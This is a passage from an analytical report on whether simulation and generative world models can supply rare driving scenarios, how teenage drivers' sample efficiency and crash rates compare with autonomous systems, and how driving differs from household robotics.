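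| Random recordings and partly synthetic rare ones | 0.748 | 0% |

The synthetic data did nearly as well as the real data, but most of the improvement came from ordinary recordings. The 11.1 percent would be two collisions in only about 18 test scenes. If two collisions were distributed at random across two sets of 18 runs, both would be in the first set about a quarter of the time. Adding rare clips from Waymo's collection did not raise the score further with either kind of data.

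The data were also synthetic only in a narrow sense, because the front-camera video was real and the generator added only the side and rear views. The experiment therefore shows that generated images can replace missing cameras, which could make millions of dashcam videos usable, but it does not show that an invented event can replace a real one.

Cheng and colleagues come closer to testing whether simulated rare situations can stand in for real ones. Their perception model, trained on 50,000 real clips, detected only 1.0 percent of trucks carrying trees. After they added 500 synthetic clips, it detected 69.7 percent, while its average precision on the regular test set went from 66.7 to 66.8 percent. Adding one percent more data had a large effect, which fits Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's argument that a rare type of situation must make up a large enough share of the training data.

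However, the generator had to learn about tree-hauling trucks from a handful of real clips, so it produced more examples of a rare sight that someone had already recorded. Driving safely around a truck also takes more than detecting it.

### Making simulated crashes more frequent

Simulation can also estimate how often a car would crash, but naive simulation needs as many trials as real driving. If a run ends in a crash with probability P, n runs produce about nP crashes. That count typically varies by √(nP), so the relative error of the estimate is about 1/√(nP). Reducing the error to 10 percent takes about 100 crashes, or 100 million runs if the crash probability is one in a million. The RAND study required so many miles for the same reason.

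Importance sampling reduces the number by making dangerous situations more common in the simulator and then correcting for it. Let p(x) be the probability of situation x on real roads and q(x) its probability in the simulator. Let I(x) be 1 if the car crashes and 0 if it does not. The estimated crash probability is

P ≈ (1/n) Σ I(x)·p(x)/q(x)

where the sum runs over the n simulated situations. For example, suppose a dangerous cut-in occurs naturally in two of every million runs, and the car crashes in half of them. Engineers make the cut-in 10,000 times as common, so that it occurs in 2 percent of runs and 1 percent end in a crash. Each crash then counts as only 1/10,000 of a crash, and the estimate is still one in a million. But about 10,000 runs now produce the 100 crashes needed.

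The difficulty is choosing which situations to make more common. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Nature*, trained simulated drivers to learn when a dangerous maneuver would be most informative. They removed the uneventful moments from the training data and joined the critical ones together, which is one remedy for the curse of rarity that Liu and Feng described. The team then drove a real automated car on test tracks among simulated vehicles, and reported that the method sped up the evaluation by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000 without biasing the result.

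Accelerated testing works well for cut-ins, because ordinary recordings show how often drivers cut in. Nobody has a similar figure for a flooded underpass or an officer hidden by traffic. If engineers assume that such a scene is ten times rarer than it is, its contribution to the estimated risk will be ten times too small. More runs can make the risk estimate for known hazards more precise, but the estimate will still leave out any hazard that the simulator never produces.

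### Whether simulated scores predict road results

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, compared real drives with simulations of the same scenes. At intersections, they looked at how close the car came to another vehicle, and the real and simulated distances had a correlation of 0.995. They then used the simulator to correct for luck in the road tests. If the scenes in the road tests look easier than average in simulation, the method adjusts the road result accordingly. The variance of the corrected estimate is

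variance = (1/n)·[1 − ρ²·k/(k + n)]·Var(F)

Here n is the number of real drives that also have a simulated version, k is the number of extra simulated scenes, ρ is the correlation, and Var(F) is the variance of the real measurement. With 138 real drives and 781 extra simulations, the estimate was as precise as one from 807 real drives alone.

The saving depends on how closely simulated and real errors correlate. When the same researchers tried the method on a four-legged robot, the correlation was only 0.07 and the raw simulator scores were almost useless. The driving result may also overstate the simulator's accuracy, because the same driving software produced both the real and simulated drives. The simulated car therefore presumably stayed close to the recorded path, where reconstruction works best. New software that drives differently would be a harder test. Luo and colleagues also estimate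 averages and say that measuring rare failures needs separate work.

Xiaomi compared six versions of its driving model in its generative simulator and on the road. The two rankings matched for hazardous lane changes and for braking too late. The correlations were −0.88 and −0.84, presumably negative because one measure rises as driving improves and the other falls. With only six versions, correlations of this size are compatible with a true strength anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.98. An exact match between the rankings would be stronger evidence, because it would happen by chance only once in 720 times. The company presents these two faults as examples, and both occur in ordinary traffic, so the result is weak evidence about how well the simulator reproduces floods or rolling roadblocks.

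The World Engine researchers also tested their method on a Huawei driving system that had already learned from 80,000 hours of driving. In simulation, further training cut its collisions with vehicles cutting in by 45.5 percent. On about 200 km of roads in Shanghai, the original model needed one human intervention and the retrained model needed none. A car that needs help once every 200 km on average would complete such a test without help 37 percent of the time, so the result is weak support for the researchers' suggestion that the gains transfer to real roads.

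Other studies compare one artificial test with another. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) tests eight driving models on the NAVSIM recordings and in the Bench2Drive simulator. The rank correlation between the overall results was 0.90, but for NAVSIM's collision-avoidance score it was only 0.45. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports a strong correlation between full simulation and a test that needs less computation. Neither result shows how well simulation predicts driving on real roads. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) includes a physical test on a small-scale platform. It finds that scores on recordings predict driving better if they give more weight to errors made when the model was uncertain.

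Wayve says that results from early studies of its GAIA-3 model closely matched its road results, and that its rejection rate for synthetic tests fell fivefold. The published accounts don't report a correlation between the simulated and road results. According to EVMagz, the company is also working with the University of Warwick on a government-funded project to find out whether such models can be used for formal safety evaluation, so even Wayve treats the question as open.

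A more relevant study would repeat Luo and colleagues' comparison on rare scenes alone. Waymo has recordings of its cars encountering floods, school buses and closed lanes. It could simulate each scene without using the recorded outcome, and report how often the simulated car made the same mistake as the real one.

### Situations that nobody recorded

The World Engine researchers say their system can find only the kinds of failure that already appear in its recordings. Mobileye's generator, Genario, also starts from known failures and varies the weather, lighting, road layout and position of obstacles. The company says in *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) that Genario is meant to extend real data, not replace it.

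Waymo makes a bolder claim, that its model can create situations its fleet never observed. This is credible for an elephant, because Genie 3 learned from a wide variety of videos. But a situation the fleet never observed isn't necessarily absent from the generator's training data. People have filmed both elephants and streets, so the generator may only need to combine them. That is still valuable, since many edge cases are new combinations of ordinary things. If a car learns to wait for an elephant, it has learned something that Waymo's own driving was unlikely to teach it.

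Xiaomi's engineers generated rare combinations from 10,000 ordinary driving clips by randomly choosing the road, traffic, weather, hazard and sequence of events for each new scene. This method can produce combinations that no engineer would have thought of, but only from elements the engineers had listed. Koopman's loose stop sign, for example, would appear only if someone had listed a worker holding one.

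Someone also has to decide what the car should do in a simulated scene. World Engine's rewards cover collisions, staying in lane and progress along the route. A Waymo car that drives past a stopped school bus without touching anyone would score well on all three. Simulation can generate thousands of stopped school buses, but a car learns to wait for them only if an engineer adds the rule to the reward or a human driver demonstrates it. This limits simulation most in scenes that depend on social conventions, such as when an officer orders the car to stay put.

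### Who checks the physics

A simulated skid depends on the vehicle model, step 3 of the cycle, and not on how realistic the snow looks. On a dry road with a friction coefficient of 0.8, a car braking from 25 mph stops in about 8 meters. On ice, with a coefficient of 0.1, it needs about 64 meters. If engineers ask a generator for an icy street but leave the vehicle model on its dry-road setting, the car will stop far too soon even though the street looks convincing, and the driving system may learn that ice is harmless.

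Conventional simulators calculate a car's motion from equations that engineers can inspect. Xiaomi's team uses them to produce collisions and cars leaving the road, but says that the variety is limited. For generated videos, the team reviews each prompt for details such as reaction time and braking distance, and people then discard videos that seem inconsistent. This catches a car that passes through a wall, but hardly anyone would see that a car stopped 10 meters too early on wet asphalt.

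A flood poses a different problem, because the car should not enter the water. The simulator must reproduce what cameras and lidar record from a flooded surface, including any clues to the depth, but it does not need to calculate whether the car would float. Waymo's examples include a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture, but its post does not compare the simulated sensor data with data from a real flood. The company could make that comparison, since the car that drove into floodwater in San Antonio had detected the water first.

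Even the objects in a scene may not match the instructions. Cheng and colleagues used a vision-language model to judge whether each generated object looked as requested. About 60 percent of their generator's objects did, compared with less than 15 percent for an earlier generator. If a generator draws a plank instead of a fallen ladder and nobody notices, the test does not show how a car responds to the ladder.

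### Whether a good generator understands the world

A generator that takes a driving action and shows what follows fits LeCun's definition of a world model, at least on the surface. Wayve (2023) called its generator, GAIA-1, a crucial step toward systems that "understand, predict, and adapt to the complexities of the real world". In the same announcement, LeCun, who was an investor in Wayve, linked GAIA-1 to the world models and planning he had long advocated. But he also objects to predicting video frame by frame, which is a reason to doubt that the generator itself has the understanding he means.

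The argument that these models understand the physical world is that a model could not continue a street scene convincingly from many viewpoints without representing solid objects and how they move. Some evidence supports this. In one of Xiaomi's examples, the causal order is right: rocks roll down a slope and reach the road before the car swerves. But the developers chose the examples. When they tested whether their model could keep track of a particular object, the overlap between the predicted outline and the true one fell from 67 percent at the start to 17 percent thirty steps later. Driving requires better tracking than that, for example to remember an officer hidden behind traffic.

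A stricter test would give the generator the first seconds of a real skid absent from its training data, along with the actual steering and braking, and compare its prediction with what happened. A different but plausible skid would satisfy most viewers but fail this test. The common scores for generated video measure whether it resembles real video overall, so they do not distinguish a merely plausible skid from an accurate one.

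Even if a generator passed, that would not show that the car understands anything, because the generator and the driving software are usually separate networks. Waymo's cars drove between cones into construction zones in May 2026, three months after the company announced its World Model. Some developers hope to connect the two networks by building the driver on top of the generator. Nvidia suggests that its real-time generator, OmniDreams, could serve as the base of a driving model, and Xiaomi has begun to test the idea. If such a model handled unrecorded kinds of scene better than an identical network trained only on driving data, that would be evidence that the knowledge needed to generate a scene also helps a car drive through it.

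## How much experience a human beginner needs

Pretraining and simulation give driving software experience it would otherwise have to gather on the road. Teenagers need little road practice before they drive alone, and critics of today's learning methods compare the two by sample efficiency, or how much experience a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. In his April 2026 lecture at Brown University, LeCun said a 17-year-old needs 20 hours of practice. He has made the comparison for years. Meta AI (2022), where he was chief scientist, compared the same 20 hours with millions or billions of labeled examples and millions of practice runs in simulation. In his undated essay *Learning From Observation*, LeCun more carefully wrote that many people drive "fairly safely" after 20 hours, while imitation learning takes hundreds of thousands of hours.

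A beginner who practices for fifty hours at 30 mph drives 1,500 miles, and Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles are about 180,000 times as many. Fifty hours is a realistic amount of practice. For *Learner Driver Experience and Teenagers' Crash Risk During the First Year*, Ehsani, Gershon and colleagues put cameras and sensors in the cars of 90 Virginia teenagers, who practiced for an average of 48.2 hours and 1,259 miles before driving alone.

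François Chollet gives such comparisons a theoretical basis in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns its priors (what it has built in before learning) and its experience into new skills. Skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer with unlimited data can make a system very good at many tasks even if it hardly generalizes. By this definition, a robotaxi could drive better than any person and still be less intelligent than a teenager. But the definition also requires accounting for what each learner started with, which the figure of 20 hours leaves out.

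### Miles of service and hours of training

Waymo logged its 271.3 million miles while running a taxi service with software that could already drive, so they shouldn't all be counted as practice. Waymo can search the recordings for training material, but the scenes its researchers accepted as rare made up only about 0.03 percent of the distance in a sample of its logs. At that rate, the 271.3 million miles contain about 81,000 miles of such scenes.

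The amount of driving a model trained on is a better measure. Here are several systems alongside the average Virginia teenager:

| Learner | Driving experience | Multiple of the teenager's | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALVINN | 5 minutes | 1/580 | Followed one kind of road at up to 20 mph |
| Virginia teenager | 48 hours | 1 | Drove alone on public roads |
| Wayve's British model, moved to the US | 500 hours of American driving | 10 | Approached its British performance, with a supervisor |
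| Huawei's model in the World Engine study | 80,000 hours | 1,700 | Drove 200 km in Shanghai with one human intervention |
| Waymo's largest scaling study | 447,000 hours | 9,300 | Predicted traffic and drove through 30-second simulated scenes |

The gap is now a factor of thousands at most, but the table doesn't show how much data any of these systems needed. Developers usually train on whatever data they have, and none of the models learned exactly the same skills as the teenager.

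Machines need very little data to learn basic lane-keeping, as ALVINN showed. Two papers on the subject are titled *Learning to Drive in a Day* (Wayve, 2018) and *Learning to Drive a Real Car in 20 Minutes* (Riedmiller, Montemerlo and Dahlkamp, 2007). Nearly all of the data they need for driving goes into learning to handle other road users, junctions and unusual scenes.

The learning method also affects how much data a system needs. *Learning to drive from a world on rails* (2021) describes a system that learns from recordings how its own car responds to steering and braking. It can then work out what a different action would have done in a recorded scene, without anyone having to try it. In the CARLA simulator, it scored 25 percent higher than the previous best system and used a fortieth of the training data. This gives some support to LeCun's belief that a system needs less experience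 if it can predict the consequences of its actions. The support is limited because the result comes from simulation, and the other vehicles in the training scenes repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does.

### Sixteen years of looking

LeCun's own slides contain an estimate of what a child has seen. A child is awake for about 16,000 hours in the first four years, and 2 million optic nerve fibers each carry about one byte a second:

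16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million bytes ≈ 1.1 × 10^14 bytes

That is slightly more than the text used to train a typical large language model, which he puts at 0.9 × 10^14 bytes. At the same 4,000 waking hours a year, a 16-year-old has been awake for 64,000 hours, or about 1,300 hours for each hour of driving practice. The true total is higher because older children sleep less. Much of that time is directly relevant to driving, since a teenager has crossed streets, ridden in cars and seen what happens when a ball rolls into the road.

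Bytes are a crude measure of experience, because one moment usually looks almost the same as the next. The estimate also leaves out any head start that evolution may have given people in recognizing objects and reading other people's intentions, which nobody can convert into hours. The teenager may also have an advantage because, as Musk remarked, people designed roads for eyes and brains.

LeCun would accept most of this. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023), lecture notes on his research program, explains that 20 hours is enough because people and animals who already understand how the world works can learn new tasks very quickly. Teenagers' prior experience is therefore consistent with his argument, but it means that the 20 hours measure how quickly a learner with an enormous amount of general experience picks up one more skill, so the proper comparison is with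 a pretrained network.

Applied Intuition, which makes software for automated vehicles, pretrains a model on millions of unlabeled dashcam clips. Herau (2026), in *Learning to Drive is a Free Gift*, likens this to the intuition about roads that people build up before they ever drive. GENCI, the French supercomputing agency, describes a project that trains on more than 1,700 hours of dashcam video from YouTube, less than 3 percent of the time a 16-year-old has been awake.

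V-JEPA 2, a video model that LeCun presents as a success, trained on a million hours of unlabeled video, or about 16 times the waking life of a 16-year-old. If only hours of watching mattered, it should be better prepared to drive than a teenager, and it may be. But a child also acts on the world, by pushing a cup off a table or misjudging a jump, and sees the result. The effects of actions are difficult to learn from video that does not record which actions were taken.

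### How safe a beginner is

A learner can pass a driving test and still be a poor driver. In their first year, 82 of the Virginia teenagers drove an average of 4,638 miles each and had 49 crashes between them that caused property damage or were serious enough to report to the police, or one crash every 7,800 miles. Waymo's rate is far lower, at one injury crash every 1.5 million miles, but it counts only crashes with injuries, while the teenagers' rate includes damage that might have gone unreported without the cameras in their cars.

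Comparing beginners and robotaxis each with adult drivers is fairer. The review *Technology-Based Interventions, Assessments, and Solutions for Safe Driving Training for Adolescents* cites research in which new drivers' risk of a crash or near-crash was almost four times that of adults over the first 18 months. Waymo reports that its robotaxis have between a fifth and a sixth of the average driver's rate of injury crashes. By these figures, the beginner's rate is roughly 20 times the robotaxi's. This is only a rough guide because it mixes near-crashes with injury crashes, but the difference is large enough to show that the teenager and the robotaxi have not learned the same thing.

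Beginners improve fast at first. McCartt, Shabanova and Leaf (2003), in *Driving experience, crashes and traffic citations of teenage beginning drivers*, surveyed 911 teenagers by telephone every six months. The risk of a first crash was 5.3 percent in the first month after licensing and averaged 2.5 percent a month over the next eleven. Measured by distance driven, the risk was highest in the first 500 miles. The teenagers reported their own crashes, but studies based on other data find the same pattern. Mayhew, Simpson and Pak (2003), in *Changes in collision rates among novice drivers during the first months*, found that crashes fell most steeply during the first six months. Night crashes, single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which a car ran off the road fell faster than others.

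The largest of these studies also separates experience from age. *Young Driver Crash Rates in New Jersey by Driving Experience* (Curry, Pfeiffer and colleagues, 2014) linked licensing records to police crash reports for 410,230 people who got their first license between the ages of 17 and 20. The table gives crashes per 10,000 drivers in a single month.

| Age when licensed | Month 1 | Month 6 | Month 12 | Month 24 |
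|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17, within a month of the birthday | 256 | 170 | 139 | 86 |
| 18 | 204 | 165 | 137 | 115 |
| 19 | 183 | 170 | 138 | 116 |
| 20 | 169 | 161 | 109 | 102 |

In their first month of driving, people who started at 18 crashed 20 percent less often than people who started just after turning 17, but this advantage had nearly vanished after six months. Among drivers who had just turned 18, those who had held a license for a year crashed a third less often than new drivers, at 141 against 212. Age and experience therefore both matter, but experience matters more.

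Neither number is exact. Curry and colleagues had no mileage data, so they could not tell whether drivers who crashed less were driving more safely or just driving less. Teenagers from poorer families tend to get licenses later and to crash more, which may hide some of the benefit of age. Some drivers also moved out of state but stayed in the records, which probably makes later months look safer than they were.

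Across all 410,230 drivers, the monthly rate fell from 229 to 98 in two years, an improvement of a little over a third of a nine in Karpathy's terms. He guessed that his team at Tesla gained two or three nines in five years, so people improve more slowly than software has, though they start from a much better level after very little practice. The human figure is rough because it doesn't account for mileage. A teenager who drives more each month improves more per mile than the monthly rates suggest.

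### Whether 20 hours is enough

About half of the Virginia teenagers had roughly the amount of practice that LeCun describes. The National Academies' *Outcomes of Variability in Teen Driving Experience and Exposure* (2025) divided the 82 teenagers into two equal groups by hours of practice, which averaged 17 in one group and 52.7 in the other. After licensing, the group with less practice had 17 crashes or near-crashes per 1,000 hours of driving and the group with more had 12, according to Virginia Tech's *New study* (2025).

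People learn to drive alone in about 20 hours, but they drive measurably better after 50 and keep improving with more practice. Ehsani and colleagues cite a Swedish study in which learners who averaged 120 hours had 46 percent fewer crashes than those with about 50. TRL, a British transport research organization, credits Sweden's lower minimum age for learners with a large increase in practice and safety, but adds that results from Norway were less encouraging.

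None of these studies assigned practice at random, and careful families may practice more. In the Virginia results, girls with more practice had fewer crashes and near-crashes in every phase, while boys with more practice had more of them as learners and in their early months of driving alone.

Crash rates may also make beginners look less skilled than they are. The 49 crashes involved only 28 of the 82 teenagers, and teenagers who scored higher on a test of sensation-seeking crashed more. Some of them could presumably have driven safely but chose not to. The National Academies note that learners with a supervising adult crash about as rarely as adults do. These learners may already have the skill and become less cautious when they drive alone, or the adult may be spotting hazards for them, as a safety driver does in a test car.

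A study in Virginia may help explain how people learn to drive so fast. Teenagers who made more errors in handling the car during their first ten hours of practice later had fewer crashes, and about six and a half more errors went with roughly half the crash rate. Ehsani and colleagues suggest that drivers learn from these errors. ALVINN had no such errors to learn from, because the human driver it copied never drifted. A beginner constantly drifts and has to correct it, so an hour of a beginner's own driving may teach more than an hour of watching an expert. The study covered only 82 drivers, though, and the association could have other causes.

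### Seeing a hazard and acting on it

Sixteen years of general knowledge may not carry over completely to driving, so a beginner may need to learn more than how to handle the car. *Effects of hazard types on drivers’ risk rating and hazard response* summarizes studies in which people watched videos of traffic. In many of them, young beginners spotted a hazard as quickly as experienced drivers but took longer to respond after seeing it. The response time depended partly on how risky the driver judged the hazard to be.

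The beginners knew what a pedestrian was and could see one, but they didn't yet treat the pedestrian as a reason to brake. Alpamayo and similar models have a comparable problem, because their written reasons often don't match their paths. People also need some practice before general knowledge guides their actions, but they close much of the gap within months.

Researchers have tried to close the gap between novice and experienced drivers faster by teaching beginners where danger is likely to come from. Short lessons in hazard-anticipation programs such as RAPT (Risk Awareness and Perception Training) changed where novices look. If a lesson about a pedestrian hidden by a truck also makes a learner check behind a hedge, the learner has taken a general rule from one example. Waymo's repairs often seem not to have generalized in this way.

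It is less clear that such lessons prevent crashes. *Hazard Perception and Prediction test* cites an estimate that adding a hazard test to the British licensing process reduced some kinds of crash, but *Why do drivers become safer over the first three months of driving?* reports that other programs, for people who have not started driving, usually bring little or no safety benefit. *A contemporary examination of the effect of driver training* describes a randomized trial in Pennsylvania that compares professional lessons, online hazard training and an unrelated safety course, with 333 learners in each group. At the New Jersey crash rates, each group would have about 40 police-reported crashes in the six months after licensing, so comparing crash counts would reveal only a large effect.

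The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2011) wrote that beginners clearly learn a great deal in their first months of driving alone, but that few researchers had studied what they learn. There is still no good account of it, so it is hard to know which part of human learning engineers should try to copy.

### Rules, teachers and restricted licenses

A teenager learns to drive from instruction as well as practice. One sentence is enough to teach a learner that a red light means stop, so the learner doesn't have to discover it from examples. Waymo's engineers do something similar when they write a rule into the software, but a teenager can apply a rule such as "let emergency vehicles through" to situations that the teacher never mentioned.

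Graduated licenses, which lift a new driver's restrictions in stages, give a rough idea of how much operating limits contribute to safety. In New Jersey, new drivers under 21 may not drive between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m., use a phone, or carry more than one passenger unless a parent is present. They can apply for a full license after a year. Curry and colleagues found that drivers who switched to a full license in the first month they were eligible had a crash rate 24 percent higher that month than those who kept the restricted license. Among drivers who switched in the eighteenth month, the rate was 81 percent higher. Crash rates rose in the month of the switch, whichever month that was. Because drivers don't lose skill when a restriction ends, part of the earlier safety came from the limits, or from driving less.

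*Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers* reports that Ohio drivers licensed at 16 had 130 crashes per 1,000 drivers in their first year with a license, compared with 180 for those licensed at 18. In New Jersey, drivers who started younger crashed more. The rules may explain the difference, because New Jersey restricts all new drivers under 21, whereas Ohio's graduated license and compulsory training cover only those under 18. However, families who can pay for early lessons may also differ in other ways. *Learning to Drive Safely* finds substantial evidence that graduated licenses improve safety, but reports that many evaluations of driver education found no benefit.

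### What a fair comparison would hold equal

In a fair test of sample efficiency, the human and the machine would start with a comparable amount of general experience, drive in the same range of places, and have to reach the same crash rate. To meet the first condition, the machine would be a pretrained model whose developers had disclosed its pretraining.

The choice of crash rate matters most, because systems need so much driving data to become more reliable than a beginner. Software would have to drive about 23,000 miles without a damaging crash to show, with 95 percent confidence, that it matches the Virginia teenagers. Nobody has published how much training data a system needs to reach that modest standard. It may be far less than Waymo uses, since Waymo's cars have to crash less often than the average adult.

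Newly licensed teenagers can drive in a wider range of places than automated cars can. In Virginia, nearly nine-tenths of learners' trips were on familiar routes, and only about a tenth of their practice was at night, yet a license then let them drive almost anywhere. They braked hard more often on unfamiliar routes, so new places were harder for them too, but nobody had to map a new town or spend months preparing before they could drive there.

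LeCun's argument is strongest for rare situations. A car meets a scene like those Waymo's researchers collected about once every 430 miles, so the average Virginia learner would have met about three in 1,259 miles of practice. A new driver's response to a fallen ladder or a police officer waving traffic through a red light is therefore very unlikely to come from having practiced that situation. The crash studies do not sort scenes by how unusual they were, so they can't show how well beginners cope with rare ones.

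The evidence supports a limited version of LeCun's claim. People who already know a lot about the world need only tens of hours of driving to reach a modest level of safety on a wide range of roads, and no published system has been shown to do the same. The evidence does not support the ratio of 180,000, or the idea that people become as safe as a robotaxi in 20 hours, since most never become that safe.

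Engineers could run a fairer comparison with data like Virginia's. They could give a pretrained model 48 hours of recorded driving, then let it drive the same roads with a safety driver. The same reviewers would count crashes and near-crashes per 1,000 hours, treating each takeover that prevented a crash as a near-crash. If the model came close to the teenagers' rate of 12 to 17, the teenager argument would be much weaker.

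Studying experienced drivers who move to a new country would avoid much of the difficulty of counting what people learn in childhood. A British tourist who rents a car in Boston usually gets by on the first day, though probably with more mistakes than at home. Researchers could put cameras in the cars of a few hundred new arrivals to measure how many hours they need to return to their usual rate of crashes and near-crashes, and compare that with the 500 hours that Wayve's model took.

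## Whether driving is a fair test of physical skill in general

In people, the ability to cope with new physical situations isn't specific to one task. A tourist who can manage Boston's roads can also manage a rented kitchen with unfamiliar taps and jar lids. Tesla is betting that the same can be true of software by using one vision network in both its cars and its humanoid robots. LeCun also generalizes from driving when he cites the absence of Level 5 cars as proof of what AI lacks. Whether such conclusions hold depends on what driving has in common with other physical work.

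### Where driving is easier

A driver tries not to touch anything. To avoid an object, a car mostly needs to know where it is and where it is going. A kitchen robot has to touch things, and then it needs to know properties that a camera doesn't show. Suppose a robot lifts a jar between two flat fingers. Each finger must press with a force of at least

N = m·g/(2μ)

where m is the mass of the jar, g is the acceleration of gravity and μ is the friction coefficient between finger and glass. For a half-kilogram jar with μ = 0.5, that is about 5 newtons. If the jar is greasy and μ falls to 0.1, it is about 25. A robot that always presses with 5 newtons will drop the greasy jar, and one that always presses with 25 may crush a paper cup. The Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*, writes that an error of less than a millimeter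 can decide whether a robot carries a glass of water or drops it.

A car also has only a few controls. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes two-armed household robots that need 18 or 19 commands fifty times a second. The model that runs them comes from Levine's company, Physical Intelligence.

Roads are standardized, and the law defines what each sign means. No law standardizes how drawers open, and unfamiliar drawer handles were a persistent problem for π0.5. A car that can't interpret a situation can also usually stop, although a stopped car can block an ambulance, but a robot halfway through lifting someone out of bed can't safely stop.

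Driving's largest advantage may be its data. A suitably equipped car records video together with the driver's steering and braking, which are the commands the software has to learn. People also cook and clean every day, but with hands that most robots lack, and hardly anybody records how hard they press.

### Where driving is harder

Automated cars move fast, and on nearly every trip they must predict what other people will do. A robot can tidy a kitchen slowly while everybody is out. Serious errors are also far less acceptable in driving than in washing dishes.

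Other physical work can be dangerous too. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, imagine a care home in 2036 where humanoid robots bring frail residents hot coffee. Such a robot would need something like a robotaxi's reliability in work that depends on touch, so it would face the main difficulties of both driving and housework. In 2018, Brooks predicted that before 2028 no robot would help elderly people with a range of physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed. In January 2026 he saw no general-purpose solution coming, according to the Los Angeles Times article *A leading roboticist punctures the hype about self-driving cars* (2026).

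### A ladder on the freeway and a jar in the kitchen

Two rare events show how different the demands can be.

| | Ladder on a freeway | Unfamiliar jar in a kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| What the machine must know | Whether the object is solid and whether the next lane is free | How the lid opens, how slippery the jar is, and how much force the glass can take |
| Time to decide | About 3 seconds | Minutes |
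| Likely cost of a mistake | A high-speed crash | Broken glass and spilled food |
| Chance of a second try | None | Good, unless the jar breaks |
| Available help | Very little in time | The owner or a remote operator |

A car traveling at 65 mph that detects a ladder 150 meters ahead would reach it in about 5 seconds. If the car brakes at 0.8 times the acceleration of gravity, it has to start within about 3 seconds to stop in time. A remote assistant may need tens of seconds just to understand the scene. Stopping on a freeway is also risky, because the driver behind may not stop in time.

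The car doesn't need to identify the object as a ladder or recognize its purpose. The robot needs much more information about the jar, but it can get it by touching the jar or asking a person. The robotics company 1X is taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 home robot whose owners can schedule an expert to supervise it remotely during unfamiliar tasks, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*.

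A car that steers around a ladder in the road has shown that it can quickly detect and avoid an unfamiliar object. This is weak evidence that the same software could learn to open an unfamiliar jar. Failing to avoid the ladder would be equally weak evidence that it couldn't, because a robot opening a jar could have minutes to look again.

### The robot data gap

Goldberg thinks the main obstacle to general-purpose robots is a shortage of data. A person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images that train a large vision-language model. Robots need video paired with motor commands, and the largest such data set he knew of in August 2025 held about one year of data. The table also includes the driving and household data for comparison.

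| Data | Approximate length |
|---|---|
| Text and images for a large vision-language model | 100,000 years |
| All videos on YouTube | 35,000 years |
| Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles to June 2026, at an assumed 25 mph | 1,200 years |
| Package handling by the robots of Goldberg's company, Ambi Robotics | 22 years |
| Largest reported data set for general robot training | 1 year |
| Recordings of mobile robots in homes, used for π0.5 | 17 days |

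Goldberg finds problems with two ways to fill the gap. Simulation works well for robots that fly or walk, but it is "notoriously unreliable" for handling objects, because tiny errors in friction or shape change the outcome. Internet videos show people folding laundry, but software can't yet recover the exact motion of their fingers from a flat image. The problem with simulation also limits what driving can tell us. The gains World Engine reports from simulated traffic may not carry over to kitchens, because its simulator didn't have to model gripping.

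He recommends putting robots to work on narrow tasks and letting them collect data as they go. His examples are Waymo's taxis and Ambi's machines, which have sorted more than 100 million packages. Both companies combine learned models with conventional engineering, and people step in when the machines get stuck. He expects such robots to move gradually into adjacent skills, such as merging onto highways in Waymo's case. Fifteen months after he wrote this, Waymo withdrew from freeways because its cars kept driving into closed lanes. This shows that even a neighboring skill can bring difficulties that years of city driving didn't solve, though the problem wasn't merging.

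Goldberg says general-purpose robots would take 100,000 years at the present rate of data collection, but that rate is unlikely to stay the same, so the figure is not a forecast. If companies recorded one year of data in the first year and doubled the amount every year after that, their total would pass 100,000 years in the seventeenth year. The comparison also assumes that robots need as much experience of their own as language models need text. Physical Intelligence disputes this assumption, although its researcher Kevin Black is Goldberg's source for the figure. Both men have a commercial stake in the answer. The Robot Report describes a heated debate among roboticists over the same choice between more data and more engineering.

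### Robots in unfamiliar homes

In the first phase of training Physical Intelligence's π0.5, 97.6 percent of the examples came from other kinds of robot, web images and similar sources. The other 2.4 percent showed mobile robots doing housework. Black and colleagues then tested the model in three real homes absent from its training data. They report that it consistently succeeded at putting dishes in the sink, items in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket, with ten trials of each task.

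Their experiments in mock homes provide more evidence about generalization. They trained versions of the model on recordings from 3 to 104 locations, holding the number of distinct training samples constant. Performance generally rose with the number of locations. The version trained on 104 locations did about as well as a model trained in the test homes, so for these chores a new home was hardly harder than a familiar one. Models without the borrowed data did much worse, even when they had trained in the test homes.

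Web data had a narrower effect. Leaving it out made no significant difference to the chores, but the robot became much worse at following instructions about kinds of objects missing from its training data. This is some evidence that general knowledge influences a robot's actions. The comparison understates the total effect of web data, because every version started from a network already pretrained on web images and text.

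The remaining failures resemble those of robotaxis. Sometimes the robot had to wipe a spill that its own arm had hidden, much as the Waymo car in Austin had to respond to a police officer it could no longer see behind traffic.

A year later, *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer Physical Intelligence model. The model often succeeded in more than 90 percent of attempts at tasks from its training data, and in 60 to 80 percent of attempts at new tasks or new pairings of task and robot. In one test, it succeeded 80 percent of the time at folding shirts with a heavy industrial robot that had never folded laundry in the training data. Ten expert operators who controlled the same robot remotely, and had never used it to fold shirts, succeeded 80.6 percent of the time.

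Ai and colleagues also retrained the model without the most varied fifth of the robot data. Its performance on new tasks fell substantially, and much more than when they removed a random fifth. Variety therefore mattered, which means practice at some household tasks helped with others. That could not happen in Mobileye's artificial task, where rare cases have nothing in common.

For longer chores, such as cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer, the robot needed a person to talk it through each step. The researchers then used such instructions to train a model to give them, and the robot did about as well with the model's instructions as with the person's.

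It is uncertain how new these tasks were. Ai and colleagues admit that their huge data set may contain related skills under other labels, and they argue that recombining such skills is the essence of this kind of generalization. It is also uncertain how new the situation is to a robotaxi that gets through a street parade.

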